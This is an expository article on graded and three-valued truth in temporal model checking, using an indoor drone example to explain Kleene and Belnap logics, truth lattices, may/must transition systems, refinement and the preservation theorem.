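# Graded and three-valued truth in the temporal verification of autonomous systems

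## Temporal properties, and why a yes or no can fall short

Temporal verification is the branch of computer science that checks temporal properties, which are statements about how a system behaves over time, such as "the drone always keeps its distance". An engineer supplies the property and a model of the system, and an algorithm works out whether the model has the property. The best-known method is model checking, which Fainekos (2005), in *An Introduction to Multi-Valued Model Checking*, describes as an algorithmic test of whether a formula holds over a model. A model checker covers every behaviour that the model allows, whereas a test flight samples only a few. Engineers use model checking on hardware designs, communication protocols, medical devices, avionics and mobile robots.

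Checking a temporal property ordinarily gives a yes or no. Since the 1990s, logicians and computer scientists have built versions that allow other answers, such as "unknown" or a degree on some scale. A drone with three states shows why these answers are useful.

### The drone as a Kripke structure

The usual model is a Kripke structure, a graph of states and transitions in which each state is labelled with the basic statements, called atomic propositions, that are true there. *Temporal logics and formal synthesis for robot planning and control* (Tumova, Verhagen and Vahs, 2026) gives the example "The robot is in the lab." A run, or path, is an infinite sequence of states in which each step follows a transition. Every state therefore needs an outgoing transition, so a modeller represents a system that has stopped by giving its last state a transition back to itself.

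The drone flies indoors and starts in a hover. Its states are h (hovering), c (in the corridor) and n (near a wall). It can certainly go from h to c, from c back to h, and from n back to h. The transition from h to n is doubtful. A gust from a ventilation shaft might push the hovering drone towards the wall, but nobody has established whether a gust that strong can occur. The basic statement "safe" means that the drone has at least 2 m of clearance. It holds at h and c and fails at n.

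Four operators describe a single run. X means "next", so X safe holds if the drone is safe one step from now. G means "always", from now on. F means "eventually", now or later. U means "until", so safe U corridor holds if the drone reaches the corridor at some point and is safe at every moment before that. Operators can also be nested, as when Tumova and colleagues write GF kitchen for a robot that keeps returning to the kitchen forever, and G(kitchen ⇒ X room) for one that visits the meeting room right after every visit to the kitchen.

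From most states more than one run is possible, so a quantifier goes in front of the temporal operator, either A for "on all paths" or E for "on some path". AG safe means that the drone is safe at every point of every run. EF corridor means that at least one run gets to the corridor. Fainekos warns that two E claims can both be true even if no single path satisfies both. If the gust is possible, the hovering drone has a run whose next state is c and another whose next state is n, but no run has both as its next state.

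The table gives the verdict on four properties, checked at h, first without the doubtful transition and then with it.

| Property | In words | h to n left out | h to n included |
|---|---|---|---|
| AG safe | the drone is always safe | true | false |
| AF corridor | the drone is bound to reach the corridor | true | false |
| EF ¬safe | the drone can end up near the wall | false | true |
| AG EF corridor | wherever it is, the drone can still get to the corridor | true | true |

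### Safety and liveness

The first property in the table, AG safe, fails because of the short run h, n. The second, AF corridor, fails because of an endless run (h, n, h, n and so on) in which the drone is blown back to the wall each time it recovers.

Alpern and Schneider (1985), in *Defining Liveness*, made this difference exact, building on a distinction that Leslie Lamport had drawn in 1977. They treat a property as a set of runs, namely the runs that satisfy it. A safety property is one where some "bad thing" never happens, and once the bad thing has happened no continuation can repair it. Write σ for a run, σᵢ for its first i states and β for any endless continuation. Then P is a safety property if, for every run σ,

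$$\sigma \notin P \;\Rightarrow\; \exists i \ge 0 \;\, \forall \beta : \; \sigma_i\beta \notin P.$$

A finite run is therefore enough to refute such a property. "Always safe" is one example, since after h, n it has been violated whatever the drone does next.

A liveness property is one where some "good thing" eventually happens, and here every finite run α still has a continuation that satisfies the property:

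$$\forall \alpha \;\, \exists \beta : \; \alpha\beta \in P.$$

"Eventually in the corridor" is a liveness property. A thousand trips between h and n do not refute it, because the next step might still lead to c. "Until" combines safety and liveness. For safe U corridor, the safety part is that the drone is never unsafe before it reaches the corridor, and the liveness part is that it does reach the corridor. Alpern and Schneider proved that every property is the conjunction of a safety property and a liveness property.

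The distinction matters when monitoring a robot in operation, because a monitor has only a finite run to check. It can detect violations of safety properties but never of pure liveness properties.

### The gust

For the property AG safe, which means that the drone is always safe, the model checker returns "false" if the modeller draws the arrow from h to n and "true" if the modeller leaves it out. Both verdicts are correct for their models, but an ordinary Kripke structure cannot record that the arrow is in doubt. The modeller therefore has to guess the answer to an open question about air currents, and that guess determines the verdict.

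The obvious reply is to be cautious and draw every arrow that might exist. For AG safe this half works. Extra transitions only add runs, so if the drone is safe on all of them, the real drone is safe too. A "false" is worth much less, because the offending run may depend on a gust that never comes. And for a property about some path, caution points the other way. Suppose the drone has to photograph the wall, so that the requirement is EF ¬safe. Now drawing the arrow is the reckless choice: the requirement comes out true on the strength of a gust that may not exist. When a formula has one quantifier inside the other, as AG EF corridor does, an extra arrow can help or hurt, and in general neither choice is the cautious one. (Later methods keep two lists, of may transitions and must transitions, for this reason.)

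One could also check both versions and compare the results. That is fine for one doubtful transition, but ten of them give 1,024 models. *Model-Checking Over Multi-Valued Logics* (Chechik, Easterbrook and Petrovykh, 2001) describes a similar conventional treatment of unknown variables. The modeller makes a separate copy of a state for each feasible combination of the variables' values, so the analysis grows with the number of combinations. For a thermostat that has not yet read the temperature, the paper avoids copying the state by giving the statement "the temperature is below the desired level" the value "maybe".

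### Truth values in a lattice

A logic with more than two truth values has to define "and" and "or" for all of them. Nearly all the work in this field uses a truth lattice, which is a partially ordered set of truth values in which any two values have a greatest lower bound, called the meet, and a least upper bound, called the join. Values higher in the order are "more true". The meet serves as "and" and the join as "or".

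The smallest useful example is ordinary logic, with false below true. Adding "unknown" between them gives a chain of three values. In any chain, the meet of two values is the lower one and the join is the higher one. Longer chains can express degrees. Fainekos imagines a group of processes trying to reach a consensus, with five values running from "nobody agreed" through "no information" to "everyone agreed".

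The truth values in a lattice need not form a chain, in which every value ranks above or below every other. In *Multi-Valued Verification of Strategic Ability*, Jamroga, Konikowska and colleagues (2023) use a diamond of four values for evidence from two sources, A and B. The top is "true", the bottom is "false", and between them lie a ("true according to A, but not necessarily B") and b (the reverse), neither of which is above the other. Suppose A is a drone's laser rangefinder and B is its camera. Only the rangefinder indicates that the drone is safe in the corridor, and only the camera indicates that it is safe where it hovers. The claim that both places are safe then gets the meet of a and b, which is "false". This is sensible because neither sensor indicates that both are safe. The claim that at least one place is safe gets their join, "true", because each sensor indicates that one of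 them is.

Temporal operators now need almost no extra definition, at least when the transitions are ordinary. "Always" is a long "and" over the moments of a run, so its value is the meet of the values at those moments. "Eventually" is a long "or", so its value is their join. Similarly, A takes the meet over all runs and E takes the join.

"Not" is harder to define. In a chain it can simply reverse the order, but Jamroga and colleagues find no uniform answer to what the opposite of "inconsistent" would be, so they avoid negation as far as they can. Chechik and colleagues keep negation but allow only lattices with a "not" that reverses the order, gives back the original value when applied twice, and swaps "and" and "or" according to De Morgan's laws.

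### Kleene's three values

The logician Stephen Kleene introduced the standard rules for the chain of three in 1938 to reason about computations that may fail to produce an output, according to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Many-Valued Logic*. Swapping p and q doesn't change the result, so six rows cover every case.

| p | q | p and q | p or q |
|---|---|---|---|
| true | true | true | true |
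| true | unknown | unknown | true |
| true | false | false | true |
| unknown | unknown | unknown | unknown |
| unknown | false | false | unknown |
| false | false | false | false |

"Not" swaps true and false and leaves unknown where it is.

Fitting, in *Kleene's Three Valued Logics and Their Children*, explains "and" through two procedures that compute p and q side by side. If either returns false, the conjunction is false and the other procedure can stop. If one returns true, the result depends on the other, and if the other never finishes, the conjunction has no value. Fitting also notes that Kleene's third value means "undetermined" rather than "probability one half", and that it follows that when an unknown statement later turns out to be true or false, a compound statement may go from unknown to a definite value but must never flip from true to false or back.

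That condition makes a three-valued verdict useful. Suppose the rangefinder gives no reading in the corridor, so that "safe" is unknown at c. With the gust left out of the model, the drone visits only h and c, and AG safe is the lower of true and unknown, which is unknown. With the gust included, the run also passes through n, where "safe" is false, so AG safe is false whatever the missing corridor reading would have been.

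Under these rules, a three-valued checker sometimes returns "unknown" even though the model contains the answer. For example, "safe or not safe" is true at c whichever way the reading turns out, but it comes out unknown because the table combines two unknowns without regard to how they are related.

### Three reasons for more than two values

The gust is one way in which two values can fall short. Jamroga and colleagues give three general reasons for wanting a richer set.

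One reason a yes or no can fall short is that the property itself may have degrees. In the running example, a team of drones measures air pollution over Cracow. "The area is polluted" has natural answers such as "highly", "much", "little" and "not at all", and it seems wasteful to reduce these to yes and no before the analysis begins. Clearance also has degrees. The drone is equally "safe" at 2.1 m and at 6 m, but an engineer would like to know which it is. Robustness, a signed margin, is one way to report the difference. Kupferman (2022), in *Multi-Valued Reasoning about Reactive Systems*, argues more broadly that although correctness is binary, people also want to know how well a system meets its specification, for example with what delay or at what cost.

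A yes or no can also fall short when the world is definite but the model of it is incomplete or in conflict. The gust is one example of this, since it either can or can't happen. Monitoring during a flight is another. Take a delivery drone with the property "eventually landed". Once the drone has landed, the property stays true whatever happens next, but until then the flight so far can't show whether it is true or false. A monitor can refute "always safe" but can never confirm it. Conflict arises when sources disagree, as when a Cracow drone registers pollution where the nearest ground sensor registers none. In classical logic, anything follows from a contradiction, but a separate value for conflicting evidence allows the rest of the analysis to go on as usual.

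The last reason is that a tool may stop checking before it has an answer, even with a complete and accurate model. Bounded model checking looks only at runs up to some length n. Suppose a warehouse robot should eventually dock at its charger, and the bound is 20 steps. If every run reaches the charger within 20 steps, the property is true. If some run does not, the result is inconclusive, because the robot might still dock at step 21. The reverse again holds for "always" properties such as "never collides". A collision within 20 steps makes the property false, but if there is none, the result is inconclusive because the robot could still collide later.

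The last two reasons are a little hard to separate. A monitor that has recorded 20 steps of a flight and a tool that has searched 20 steps deep both lack information about later steps, and which of them has an "incomplete model" depends partly on how the term is defined. The practical difference is that more computing time may settle the warehouse robot's case but will not reveal how strong the gusts are. Degrees of pollution differ from both cases because "little" is already a complete answer.

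### Where the methods came from

Jan Łukasiewicz published a three-valued logic in 1920, prompted partly by statements about the future such as Aristotle's "there will be a sea battle tomorrow". The use of additional truth values in verification goes back to Melvin Fitting's work on modal logic, the logic of necessity and possibility, to which temporal logic belongs. Fitting (1991) studied one family of logics in which statements take many values at each possible world, and another in which the links between worlds do too. Fitting's *Many-Valued Modal Logics II* (1992) explains the second family with a panel of experts who each have their own view of which situations are worth considering. The truth values are sets of experts, and a statement's value is the set of those who accept it. If two independent experts assess the drone and only expert 1 thinks the gust is worth considering, the transition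 from h to n has the value {1}. "Safe in every next state", checked at h, has the value {2}, because only expert 2 accepts it.

Bruns and Godefroid (1999), in *Model Checking Partial State Spaces with 3-Valued Temporal Logics*, brought the third value into model checking. To handle systems with too many states to explore, they used one dummy state, where every basic statement is unknown, to represent the whole unexplored part. They proved that a verdict of true or false on the partial model also holds for the complete system. A year later, their *Generalized Model Checking* showed that two ordinary checks can replace any three-valued one. In the 1999 models, however, only the labels on states can be unknown, not the transitions, so these models do not fit the drone's gust.

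Chechik and colleagues allowed truth values from any lattice with a well-behaved "not", and put them on transitions as well as on labels. *Multi-Valued Symbolic Model-Checking* sets out the theory behind their tool, XChek. In the thermostat example, they merge two descriptions of one device, one of its heater and one of its air conditioner. The descriptions differ on whether the device can go from one of its idle states back to the other, so that transition gets the value "maybe" in the merged model. The arrow from h to n should have the same value.

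## Deciding what the extra truth values mean

In the thermostat example, "maybe" can mean either that the device has not yet read the temperature or that two descriptions of the device disagree about a transition. A reading would settle the first case, but the second requires finding out which description is wrong. The builder of a multi-valued model has to decide what an extra value means before choosing a lattice, because rules for "and", "or" and "not" that suit one meaning can give nonsensical results for another.

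### Four meanings of a middle value

Ciucci, Dubois and Lawry (2014), in *Borderline vs. unknown*, use examples to distinguish two of the meanings a middle truth value can have, borderline and unknown. Paul is borderline tall, and nobody knows whether George is single. A three-valued logic gives "Paul is tall" and "George is single" the same middle value and combines them by the same truth tables. But Paul's height is already known, and measuring him again wouldn't help because the word "tall" is vague. "Single" has a precise meaning, so checking a marriage register would settle George's case.

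The middle value can also mean that sources conflict or that the outcome depends on chance. One way to tell the four meanings apart is to ask what would remove the middle value.

| Meaning | Drone example | What would remove the middle value | What fits |
|---|---|---|---|
| the property holds to a degree | "comfortably clear of the wall" at 2.1 m | only moving the drone | a chain of any length |
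| information is missing | the rangefinder gives no reading | a reading | false, unknown, true |
| sources conflict | the rangefinder indicates a clear corridor, the camera an obstacle | deciding which one to trust | a lattice with room for disagreement |
| an event has a probability | a strong gust hits one hover in ten | waiting to see what happens | probability theory |

Probabilities differ from the other readings of the extra truth values in how they combine. A modeller can use them as truth values because the numbers from 0 to 1 form a chain, but "and" in a chain takes the lower value, and the probability of two events together is not always the lower of their probabilities. If a gust and a camera fault each have probability 0.5, the probability of both can be anything from 0 to 0.5, depending on how the two are linked. The philosopher Hans Reichenbach called probabilities truth values.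 In lecture slides, the computer scientist Didier Dubois (2011) lists this among several cases where logicians gave in to the temptation to make truth degrees express knowledge or belief.

### Choosing a lattice

The chain of false, unknown and true is usually enough to represent missing information. Jamroga and colleagues also describe a four-valued chain, with two values between false and true. In runtime monitoring, these two values can mean "not proved false yet" and "still possibly true". In reasoning from evidence, they can mean that there is little or much evidence for a statement. Bruns and Godefroid, in *Model Checking with Multi-Valued Logics*, similarly present the fuzzy chain, which contains all real numbers from 0 to 1, as the three-valued chain with more degrees of certainty.

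Those four values are degrees of evidence. The four answers about pollution, from "not at all" to "highly", are degrees of pollution, but they also form a chain. Because the two diagrams are identical, the modeller has to write down whether the values represent degrees of evidence or of pollution.

Truth values that measure evidence along a chain can also fail to distinguish evenly balanced evidence from no evidence. Jamroga and colleagues suggest that a statement's value could be the amount of evidence for it in a set of event logs minus the amount against. The value is then zero both when ten logs support the statement and ten oppose it, and when there are no logs. The paper mentions that a partially ordered lattice could also take account of the number of conflicts and the amount of evidence.

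The simplest lattice for conflict is the two-source diamond, which the literature calls 2×2. Bruns and Godefroid read its values as pairs of verdicts, so (1, 0) means that one party considers the statement true and the other considers it false. This reading requires both parties to always have an opinion. Jamroga and colleagues instead read the value a as meaning that A considers the statement true, whether B considers it false or has no opinion. They add that a could equally stand for "false according to A". The modeller chooses between these readings by picking the designated values, those that count as true. If A is the rangefinder, designating a and "true" means that a statement counts as true exactly when the rangefinder indicates that it is.

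For the drones over Cracow, Jamroga and colleagues build a larger lattice from two diamonds. Each drone compares its own sensor with the nearest ground sensor, and either sensor may indicate pollution, clean air or nothing. The nine combinations map to seven values of "the area is polluted":

| | Ground: polluted | Ground: no reading | Ground: clean |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Drone: polluted** | true | true by drone | true by drone |
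| **Drone: no reading** | true by ground | unknown | false by ground |
| **Drone: clean** | true by ground | false by drone | false |

"Unknown" is in the middle of the order, with the two partly true values above it and the two partly false values below it. Neither value in a pair ranks above the other.

The table's policy is to give "polluted" a value above "unknown" when the sensors contradict each other, whichever of them indicates pollution. This is sensible for a pollution patrol, since a missed cloud is presumably worse than a false alarm. Using the same table for "the corridor is clear" would be incautious, because the statement would still rank above "unknown" when the camera detects an obstacle that the rangefinder misses. The table also assigns "true by drone" both when the ground sensor is silent and when it contradicts the drone, so that value cannot be used to find faulty ground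 sensors.

The paper evaluates what drones can guarantee by choosing their route. In a model with two drones and four locations, drone 1 has a route on which it is certain to find pollution at some point, so this ability has the value "true". Its ability to register pollution at every point of the mission is only "unknown", because no sensor covers the starting location. The value of "always" is the meet of the values at each point, so a flight that includes one location without readings can't get a value higher than "unknown", however polluted the other locations are.

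### The truth order and the information order

So far "higher" has meant "more true". A second order ranks values by how much information they carry, and the standard example is a four-valued logic that the philosopher Nuel Belnap proposed in 1977. Belnap imagined a computer that stores reports from several sources without assessing them. The value of a statement records what the computer has been told about it. *Remarks on Semantic Information and Logic* calls the four values "told true but not false", "told false but not true", "told neither true nor false" and "told both true and false".

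In the truth order, false is at the bottom and true is at the top. "Neither" and "both" are in between and are not ranked against each other. In the information order, "neither" is at the bottom, because the computer has received no reports, and "both" is at the top, because it has received reports of truth and of falsity, which conflict. True and false are in the middle of this order, not ranked against each other, because each records only one kind of report.

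"Unknown" is Belnap's "neither", so it has a place in both the truth order and the information order. It is halfway up the truth order because the statement could still turn out true or false, and at the bottom of the information order because every other value results from adding reports to it. Ciucci and Dubois note that Belnap's logic becomes Kleene's without the value for contradiction, and the philosopher Graham Priest's Logic of Paradox without the value for ignorance.

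In verification, the truth order supplies "and" and "or" as its meet and join, and the information order describes what happens when somebody fills in a gap in the model. If the parts of a statement built with "and", "or" and "not" move up the information order, the whole statement moves up or stays where it is. In Kleene's logic nothing lies above true or false, so further information cannot change a definite verdict. Belnap's logic guarantees less, because "both" lies above true, and one contrary report can turn a verdict of true into "both".

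Belnap's table makes "both and neither" false, which is surprising but follows from what the values mean. Suppose the rangefinder indicates that the corridor is clear, the camera indicates that it isn't, and neither has any information on the battery. The claim that the corridor is clear and the battery is charged is then false rather than "both", because the camera's report contradicts it and nothing supports the whole of it.

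A more troublesome entry in Belnap's table makes the conjunction of two true statements true. In the drone example, only the rangefinder confirms the statement about the corridor, and only the camera confirms the one about where the drone hovers. Belnap's logic counts both statements as true, since no sensor contradicts them, and therefore counts their conjunction as true, whereas it was "false" in the two-source diamond. In *Reasoning about ignorance and contradiction*, Dubois shows that this entry fails if a conjunction has to come from a single source. Pooling the reports makes sense for sensors that cover different places, but the diamond is the better choice if the engineer wants at least one sensor to confirm the whole claim.

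Belnap's reading also assumes that the sources report only true or false. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Supplement to Truth Values*, it works perfectly well only for one isolated computer with such sources. If four computers each pass one of Belnap's values to a server, the server may receive any subset of the four values, which makes 16 possible values. The designer of a ground station that collects verdicts from a fleet of drones therefore has to decide whether to keep all 16 or lose some detail.

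### Is "unknown" a truth value at all?

A connective is truth-functional if the value of a compound statement depends only on the values of its parts. Every truth table assumes this, and it fails for missing information. That is why "safe or not safe" came out unknown under Kleene's tables, and a cleverer table wouldn't help. "George is single or George is single" is unknown, whereas "George is single or George is not single" is certainly true, yet a table has only one entry for "unknown or unknown". (Temporal formulas inherit the problem.)

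This problem also affects sentences that people might write in a specification. Suppose the drone's position signal has dropped out, and the ground station's data show only that the drone is either hovering or in the corridor. "Hovering" and "in the corridor" are then both unknown. Exactly one of them must be true, yet Kleene's tables return "unknown" for both "hovering or in the corridor" and "hovering and in the corridor".

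The verdict can also depend on the wording. If the rangefinder works and the state of the camera is unknown, Kleene's tables make "the camera works or the rangefinder works" true. They make "the camera works, or it doesn't and the rangefinder works" unknown, although the two sentences have the same meaning in ordinary logic. Ciucci and colleagues give the general form of this example, comparing *a* or *b* with *a* or (not *a* and *b*).

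Dubois and Henri Prade attribute the problem to confusing degrees of truth with degrees of belief. In *Possibility theory, probability theory and multiple-valued logics* (2001), they argue that degrees of truth usually follow truth tables, but degrees of belief cannot. A representation of belief based on truth tables at worst reduces to plain true and false, and at best can express very little.

Their alternative is possibility theory, which in its simplest form keeps a set of all the situations that the available information allows. A statement φ is necessary, written N(φ) = 1, if it holds in all of them. It is possible, written Π(φ) = 1, if it holds in at least one. "Unknown" then means possible but not necessary. Necessity obeys a table for "and", but for "or" there is only an inequality:

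$$N(\varphi \wedge \psi) = \min(N(\varphi), N(\psi)), \qquad N(\varphi \vee \psi) \ge \max(N(\varphi), N(\psi)).$$

With the position signal gone, "hovering" and "in the corridor" both have necessity 0, but "hovering or in the corridor" has necessity 1. If a truth table always set N(p or q) equal to the larger of N(p) and N(q), then N(p or not p) = 1 would require N(p) = 1 or N(not p) = 1 for every statement p, and the theory could no longer represent anything as unknown.

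Dubois extended the attack to Belnap in *On Ignorance and Contradiction Considered as Truth-Values* (2008), arguing that the four-valued logic confuses truth values with states of information. Wansing and Belnap replied in *Generalized truth values* (2010). Reading the values as what a computer has been told suggests a defence, because a statement's value then describes the reports the computer has received and makes no claim about the world. *Remarks on Semantic Information and Logic* stresses that being told that a statement is false differs from not being told that it is true. If a computer has received no report about George, the value "neither" correctly records that it has not been told that he is single or that he is not.

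This defence seems sound for a database that only stores reports. It is less useful in verification, where an engineer wants to know what follows from the information and would be frustrated by a checker that left out obvious conclusions.

Even so, an engineer can accept the objection and keep Kleene's tables. As Dubois grants in *Reasoning about ignorance and contradiction*, the tables never produce a wrong definite answer. They only return "unknown" too often. They also take little computation, whereas a set of allowed situations can double in size with every open question. Ciucci and colleagues restate a result of Lawry and Tang that the tables lose nothing under two conditions. The statement must use its basic statements only unnegated (or only negated), and the information must allow both the situation where all the open basic statements are true and the one where all of them are false.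 The missing position signal violates the second condition, because the drone cannot be in both places. Ten unrelated sensors that have yet to report would satisfy it.

Degrees of truth face a similar objection, though a more disputed one. Suppose clearances of 2.1 m and 2.3 m are both borderline cases of "comfortably clear". The tables make "2.1 m is comfortable and 2.3 m is not" borderline too, although no sensible way of drawing the line would make it true. The philosopher Kit Fine proposed that a vague sentence is "supertrue" if it is true on every admissible way of making its words precise. On this account, the sentence about clearances is false. Ciucci and colleagues show that the mathematics is identical to that of possibility and necessity. The interpretation differs, because here there is no single correct line to discover.

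### The trouble with "not"

Kleene's "not" leaves unknown unchanged, but this is only one option. Bruns and Godefroid compare three kinds of negation. Boolean negation requires a value and its opposite to have "true" as their join and "false" as their meet, so unknown has no opposite in the three-valued chain. De Morgan negation, the kind that Chechik and colleagues require, gives Kleene's rule. Heyting negation takes the greatest value whose meet with the original is false, so the opposite of unknown is false.

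The choice between Heyting and De Morgan negation matters in a rule such as "land if the drone is not safe". When "safe" is unknown, Heyting negation makes "not safe" false, so the drone keeps flying. Bruns and Godefroid choose De Morgan negation because their main application is partial information.

In the diamond, even the diagram doesn't determine what negation does to the two side values. If they mean "true according to A only" and "true according to B only", and each source denies what it does not affirm, negation swaps them. Negation leaves them unchanged if they mean "neither" and "both". A source that affirms a statement denies its opposite, so conflicting reports on one are also conflicting reports on the other. Negation is even harder to define for the pollution lattice, where two methods give different results. When the drone's sensor indicates pollution and the ground sensor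 indicates clean air, "polluted" is partly true. Turning the lattice upside down would make "clean" partly false, but applying the table's policy to "clean", with the roles of the readings exchanged, would make it partly true.

Jamroga and colleagues therefore replace negation with a comparison of degrees, which they write as an arrow:

$$[\varphi_1 \to \varphi_2] = \begin{cases} \text{true} & \text{if } [\varphi_1] \le [\varphi_2], \\ \text{false} & \text{otherwise.} \end{cases}$$

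The square brackets stand for the value of a formula. The result is always true or false, whatever lattice the two formulas use. The language also has names for the truth values, so a specification can refer to them. "Unknown → drone 1 can always register pollution" checks whether the ability has at least the value unknown, meaning that there is no evidence against it. This formula is true in the four-location model, but it becomes false if "true" replaces "unknown". An arrow between the two drones' abilities to find pollution tests whether drone 2 is at least as good at it as drone 1. Arrows in both directions test whether two values are equal, for instance to check whether a drone can reach a place where only the ground sensor indicates pollution.

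The arrow differs somewhat from the "if ... then" of everyday logic. "Safe → safe" is true even when "safe" is unknown, whereas Kleene's conditional would be unknown. When two values are incomparable in the lattice, the arrow is false in both directions. "Safe → false" is true only if "safe" has the lowest value, so it means that the evidence fully refutes safety, rather than simply "not safe". A landing rule based on this formula would have the same defect as Heyting negation. A cautious rule would land the drone unless "true → safe" holds. The arrow also makes the checking algorithm more complicated.

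### Signs of a wrong choice

Storing "unknown" as 0.5 is a common mistake that shows up only when somebody uses the verdicts. Suppose one waypoint on a route gets 0.5 because a survey found middling clearance, and another gets 0.5 because nobody has surveyed it. Their average is 0.5, so the route looks mediocre throughout, although the drone might hit a wall at the unsurveyed waypoint. *If I don't know, should I infer?* (2017) discusses a many-valued logic that avoids this by placing the value for ignorance outside the truth scale. An average then has to leave the unsurveyed waypoint out or report it separately.

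Another sign is an "unknown" that remains after the engineers add more data, such as readings from a third sensor. The sources may be in conflict, or the property may be a matter of degree. A definite verdict that later flips is also suspicious. In Kleene's logic, new information that only fills gaps cannot change a definite verdict, so either a report has been withdrawn or overruled, or the drone or its surroundings have changed since the first verdict.

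Probably the easiest mistake is to read a degree as a probability, because both are numbers between 0 and 1. Suppose a checker gives "the route is comfortably clear" the value 0.7, the lowest degree of clearance along the route. The clearance is the same on every flight, but an operator who reads 0.7 as a 70% chance will expect trouble on three flights out of ten. Two such flights in a row still have the value 0.7, because the meet of 0.7 and 0.7 is 0.7, whereas two independent events, each with a 70% chance, would both happen only 49% of the time.

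## Modelling uncertain transitions as possible or certain

The doubt about the gust comes from missing information, but the value "unknown" now has to go on an arrow of the drone's graph rather than on a label. The standard method keeps one list of may transitions, which the real system possibly has, and another of must transitions, which it certainly has. All four of the drone's arrows are may transitions. Three, from h to c, from c to h and from n to h, are also must transitions.

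Larsen and Thomsen introduced models of this kind in *A modal process logic* (1988) to write specifications that leave some decisions open. Larsen explains in *Modal Specifications* that designers refine a large system in many small steps, but specifications in the process algebras of the time fixed the finished system's behaviour from the start. With two lists, a designer can require some transitions, allow others and forbid the rest. The loosest specification allows everything and requires nothing, so every system implements it. In verification, the same lists record what an engineer knows about a system.

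### The model and its rules for one step

Godefroid's *May/Must Abstraction-Based Software Model Checking For Sound Verification and Falsification* defines the full model. It has a finite set of states, a list of may transitions and a list of must transitions, and at each state every basic statement is true, unknown or false. Every must transition is also a may transition, since whatever certainly exists also possibly exists. The definition combines Larsen and Thomsen's transitions with Bruns and Godefroid's three-valued labels, and Godefroid credits it to Michael Huth, Radha Jagadeesan and David Schmidt. An ordinary Kripke structure is the special case where the two lists are the same and no label is unknown. Models that allow doubt only on labels, or only on transitions, are as expressive as the full model, because one can translate each kind into the others.

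A "must" transition certainly exists, but the drone may not take it. For example, if somebody confirms the gust, h has must transitions to both c and n, although the drone can only take one of them at a time.

The formula AX φ means that φ holds in every next state. Its value at a state s is

$$[s \models AX\varphi] = \begin{cases} \text{true} & \text{if } \varphi \text{ is true at every may successor of } s, \\ \text{false} & \text{if } \varphi \text{ is false at some must successor of } s, \\ \text{unknown} & \text{otherwise.} \end{cases}$$

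To prove a claim about all successors, one has to consider every arrow that might exist. To refute it, one needs a counterexample whose arrow certainly exists. For EX φ, which means that φ holds in some next state, the lists change places:

$$[s \models EX\varphi] = \begin{cases} \text{true} & \text{if } \varphi \text{ is true at some must successor of } s, \\ \text{false} & \text{if } \varphi \text{ is false at every may successor of } s, \\ \text{unknown} & \text{otherwise.} \end{cases}$$

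AX safe is unknown at h. It isn't true, because n is a may successor and is unsafe, and it isn't false, because the only must successor, c, is safe. Other formulas still have definite values at h. Because the transition to c is certain, EX corridor is true and AX ¬safe is false.

A transition can also have one of three truth values. It is true if it is a must transition, unknown if it is only possible, and false if it is missing. The rule for AX then amounts to Kleene's "if the transition exists, φ holds in its target state". Jamroga and colleagues treat may/must models as a special case of models with many-valued transitions.

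### "Always" and "eventually"

*Abstract Model Repair* (Chatzieleftheriou, Bonakdarpour and colleagues, 2015) defines a may path as one that can use any may transition and a must path as one that uses only must transitions.

| Formula | True if | False if |
|---|---|---|
| AG φ | φ is true at every state of every may path | some must path reaches a state where φ is false |
| EF φ | some must path reaches a state where φ is true | φ is false at every state of every may path |
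| AF φ | every may path reaches a state where φ is true | φ is false all along some endless must path |
| EG φ | φ is true all along some endless must path | every may path reaches a state where φ is false |

In all other cases the value is unknown. "Until" works the same way. For example, A(φ U ψ) is true if every may path reaches a state where ψ is true, with φ true at every earlier state on the path.

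The word "endless" in the last two rows matters because a must path can stop. Suppose neither arrow out of h were certain. The must path from n would then end at h without reaching the corridor. This wouldn't refute AF corridor, because the real drone would still go somewhere from h and might go to c. Similarly, a monitor can't refute "eventually" from an unfinished run. A finite must path is enough to refute AG or prove EF, since later steps can't undo what it has reached.

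An algorithm can calculate whether the drone is always safe without listing the paths. *Expressiveness and Completeness in Abstraction* (Gazda and Willemse, 2012) uses the standard description of "always" and "eventually" as fixed points, which are values that stay the same when a rule is applied again. The drone is always safe if it is safe now and always safe from every next state. So the algorithm first sets AG safe to true at every state, then repeatedly recalculates each state's value as the meet of "safe" and AX of the previous round's values.

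| Round | h | c | n |
|---|---|---|---|
| start | true | true | true |
| 1 | true | true | false |
| 2 | unknown | true | false |
| 3 | unknown | unknown | false |

A fourth round changes nothing. The verdict becomes uncertain first at h, because of the arrow to n, and one round later at c, whose only successor is h. The verdict at n is false whether or not there is a gust, because a drone near the wall is already unsafe. For "eventually", the algorithm starts from false instead and uses the join.

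"Always safe" is therefore unknown at h. It becomes true if an engineer rules out the gust and deletes the arrow, and false if the engineer confirms the gust and the arrow becomes a must transition. AF corridor and EF ¬safe are also unknown at h until the gust is ruled out or confirmed. But AG EF corridor, the claim that the drone can reach the corridor from wherever it is, is already true, because every state on a may path has a must path to c. This includes n, from which the drone can certainly return to h and go on to c. For nested formulas like this one, neither drawing the doubtful arrow nor leaving it out was the cautious choice in general.

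### Refinement

A refinement is a model that settles some of what a partial model leaves open. An engineer can settle an unknown label, turn a may transition into a must transition, or delete a may transition that is not a must transition. Deleting a must transition, adding a new transition or reversing a definite label would contradict the original model.

The refined model can also have more states than the original, so the exact definition pairs up the states of the two models. Whenever a state s of the partial model is paired with a state t of the refined one, three conditions must hold:

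1. Every basic statement that is true or false at s has the same value at t.
2. For every must transition from s to some s′, there is a must transition from t to some t′ paired with s′.
3. For every may transition from t to some t′, there is a may transition from s to some s′ paired with t′.

Because of the extra states, the drone's model has more refinements than the graph with the arrow and the graph without it. If the building switches its ventilation off for good as soon as the drone first leaves its hover, a complete model needs two hovering states, h₁ with the ventilation on and h₂ with it off. The drone can go from h₁ to c or n, from either of those to h₂, and from h₂ only to c. Pairing h with both h₁ and h₂ satisfies all three conditions. In this model, AG safe is false at h₁, since a gust can come once, but AF corridor is true, since it can't come again. These properties were either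 both true or both false in the two simple versions of the graph, so an engineer who checked only those versions would have missed this possibility.

### Why definite verdicts carry over

The preservation theorem is the main reason for using these models. If a formula is true or false at a state s of a partial model, it has the same value at every state t paired with s in a refinement. If the model describes the real system correctly, the system is one of the refinements, so a verdict of true or false also holds for the system.

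The proof is by induction on how the formula is built. For basic statements, condition 1 is what the theorem claims. For "not", "and" and "or", the result follows because in Kleene's tables extra information about the parts never reverses a definite value of the whole.

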